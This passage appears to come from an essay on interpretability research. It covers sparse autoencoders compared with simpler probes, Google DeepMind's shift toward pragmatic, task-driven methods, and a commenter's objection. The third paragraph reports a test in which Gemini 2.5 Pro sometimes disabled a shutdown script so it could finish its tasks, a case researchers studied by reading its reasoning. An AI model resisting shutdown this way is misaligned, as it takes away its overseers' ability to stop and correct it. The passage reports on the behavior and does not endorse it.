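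The dictionary did help clean the data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, so the probe benefited from the dictionary too. But a dictionary may not be necessary even for this, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such patterns about as well with simpler methods.

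Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after these results and similar ones from other groups. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that the team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely dictionaries rebuilt activations, without learning much about whether the dictionaries were useful. The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first. It still considers dictionaries powerful for discovering unexpected things, but for a known target it recommends building a dataset for that target.

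Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve activations. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had caused the behavior. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. Ordinary text was more useful for explaining this incident than any of the representations in the table.

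One commenter on the post objected that choosing research by its expected benefit steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. The objection is stronger for scientific discovery than for monitoring, where people know what they want to detect and can measure how often they miss it.
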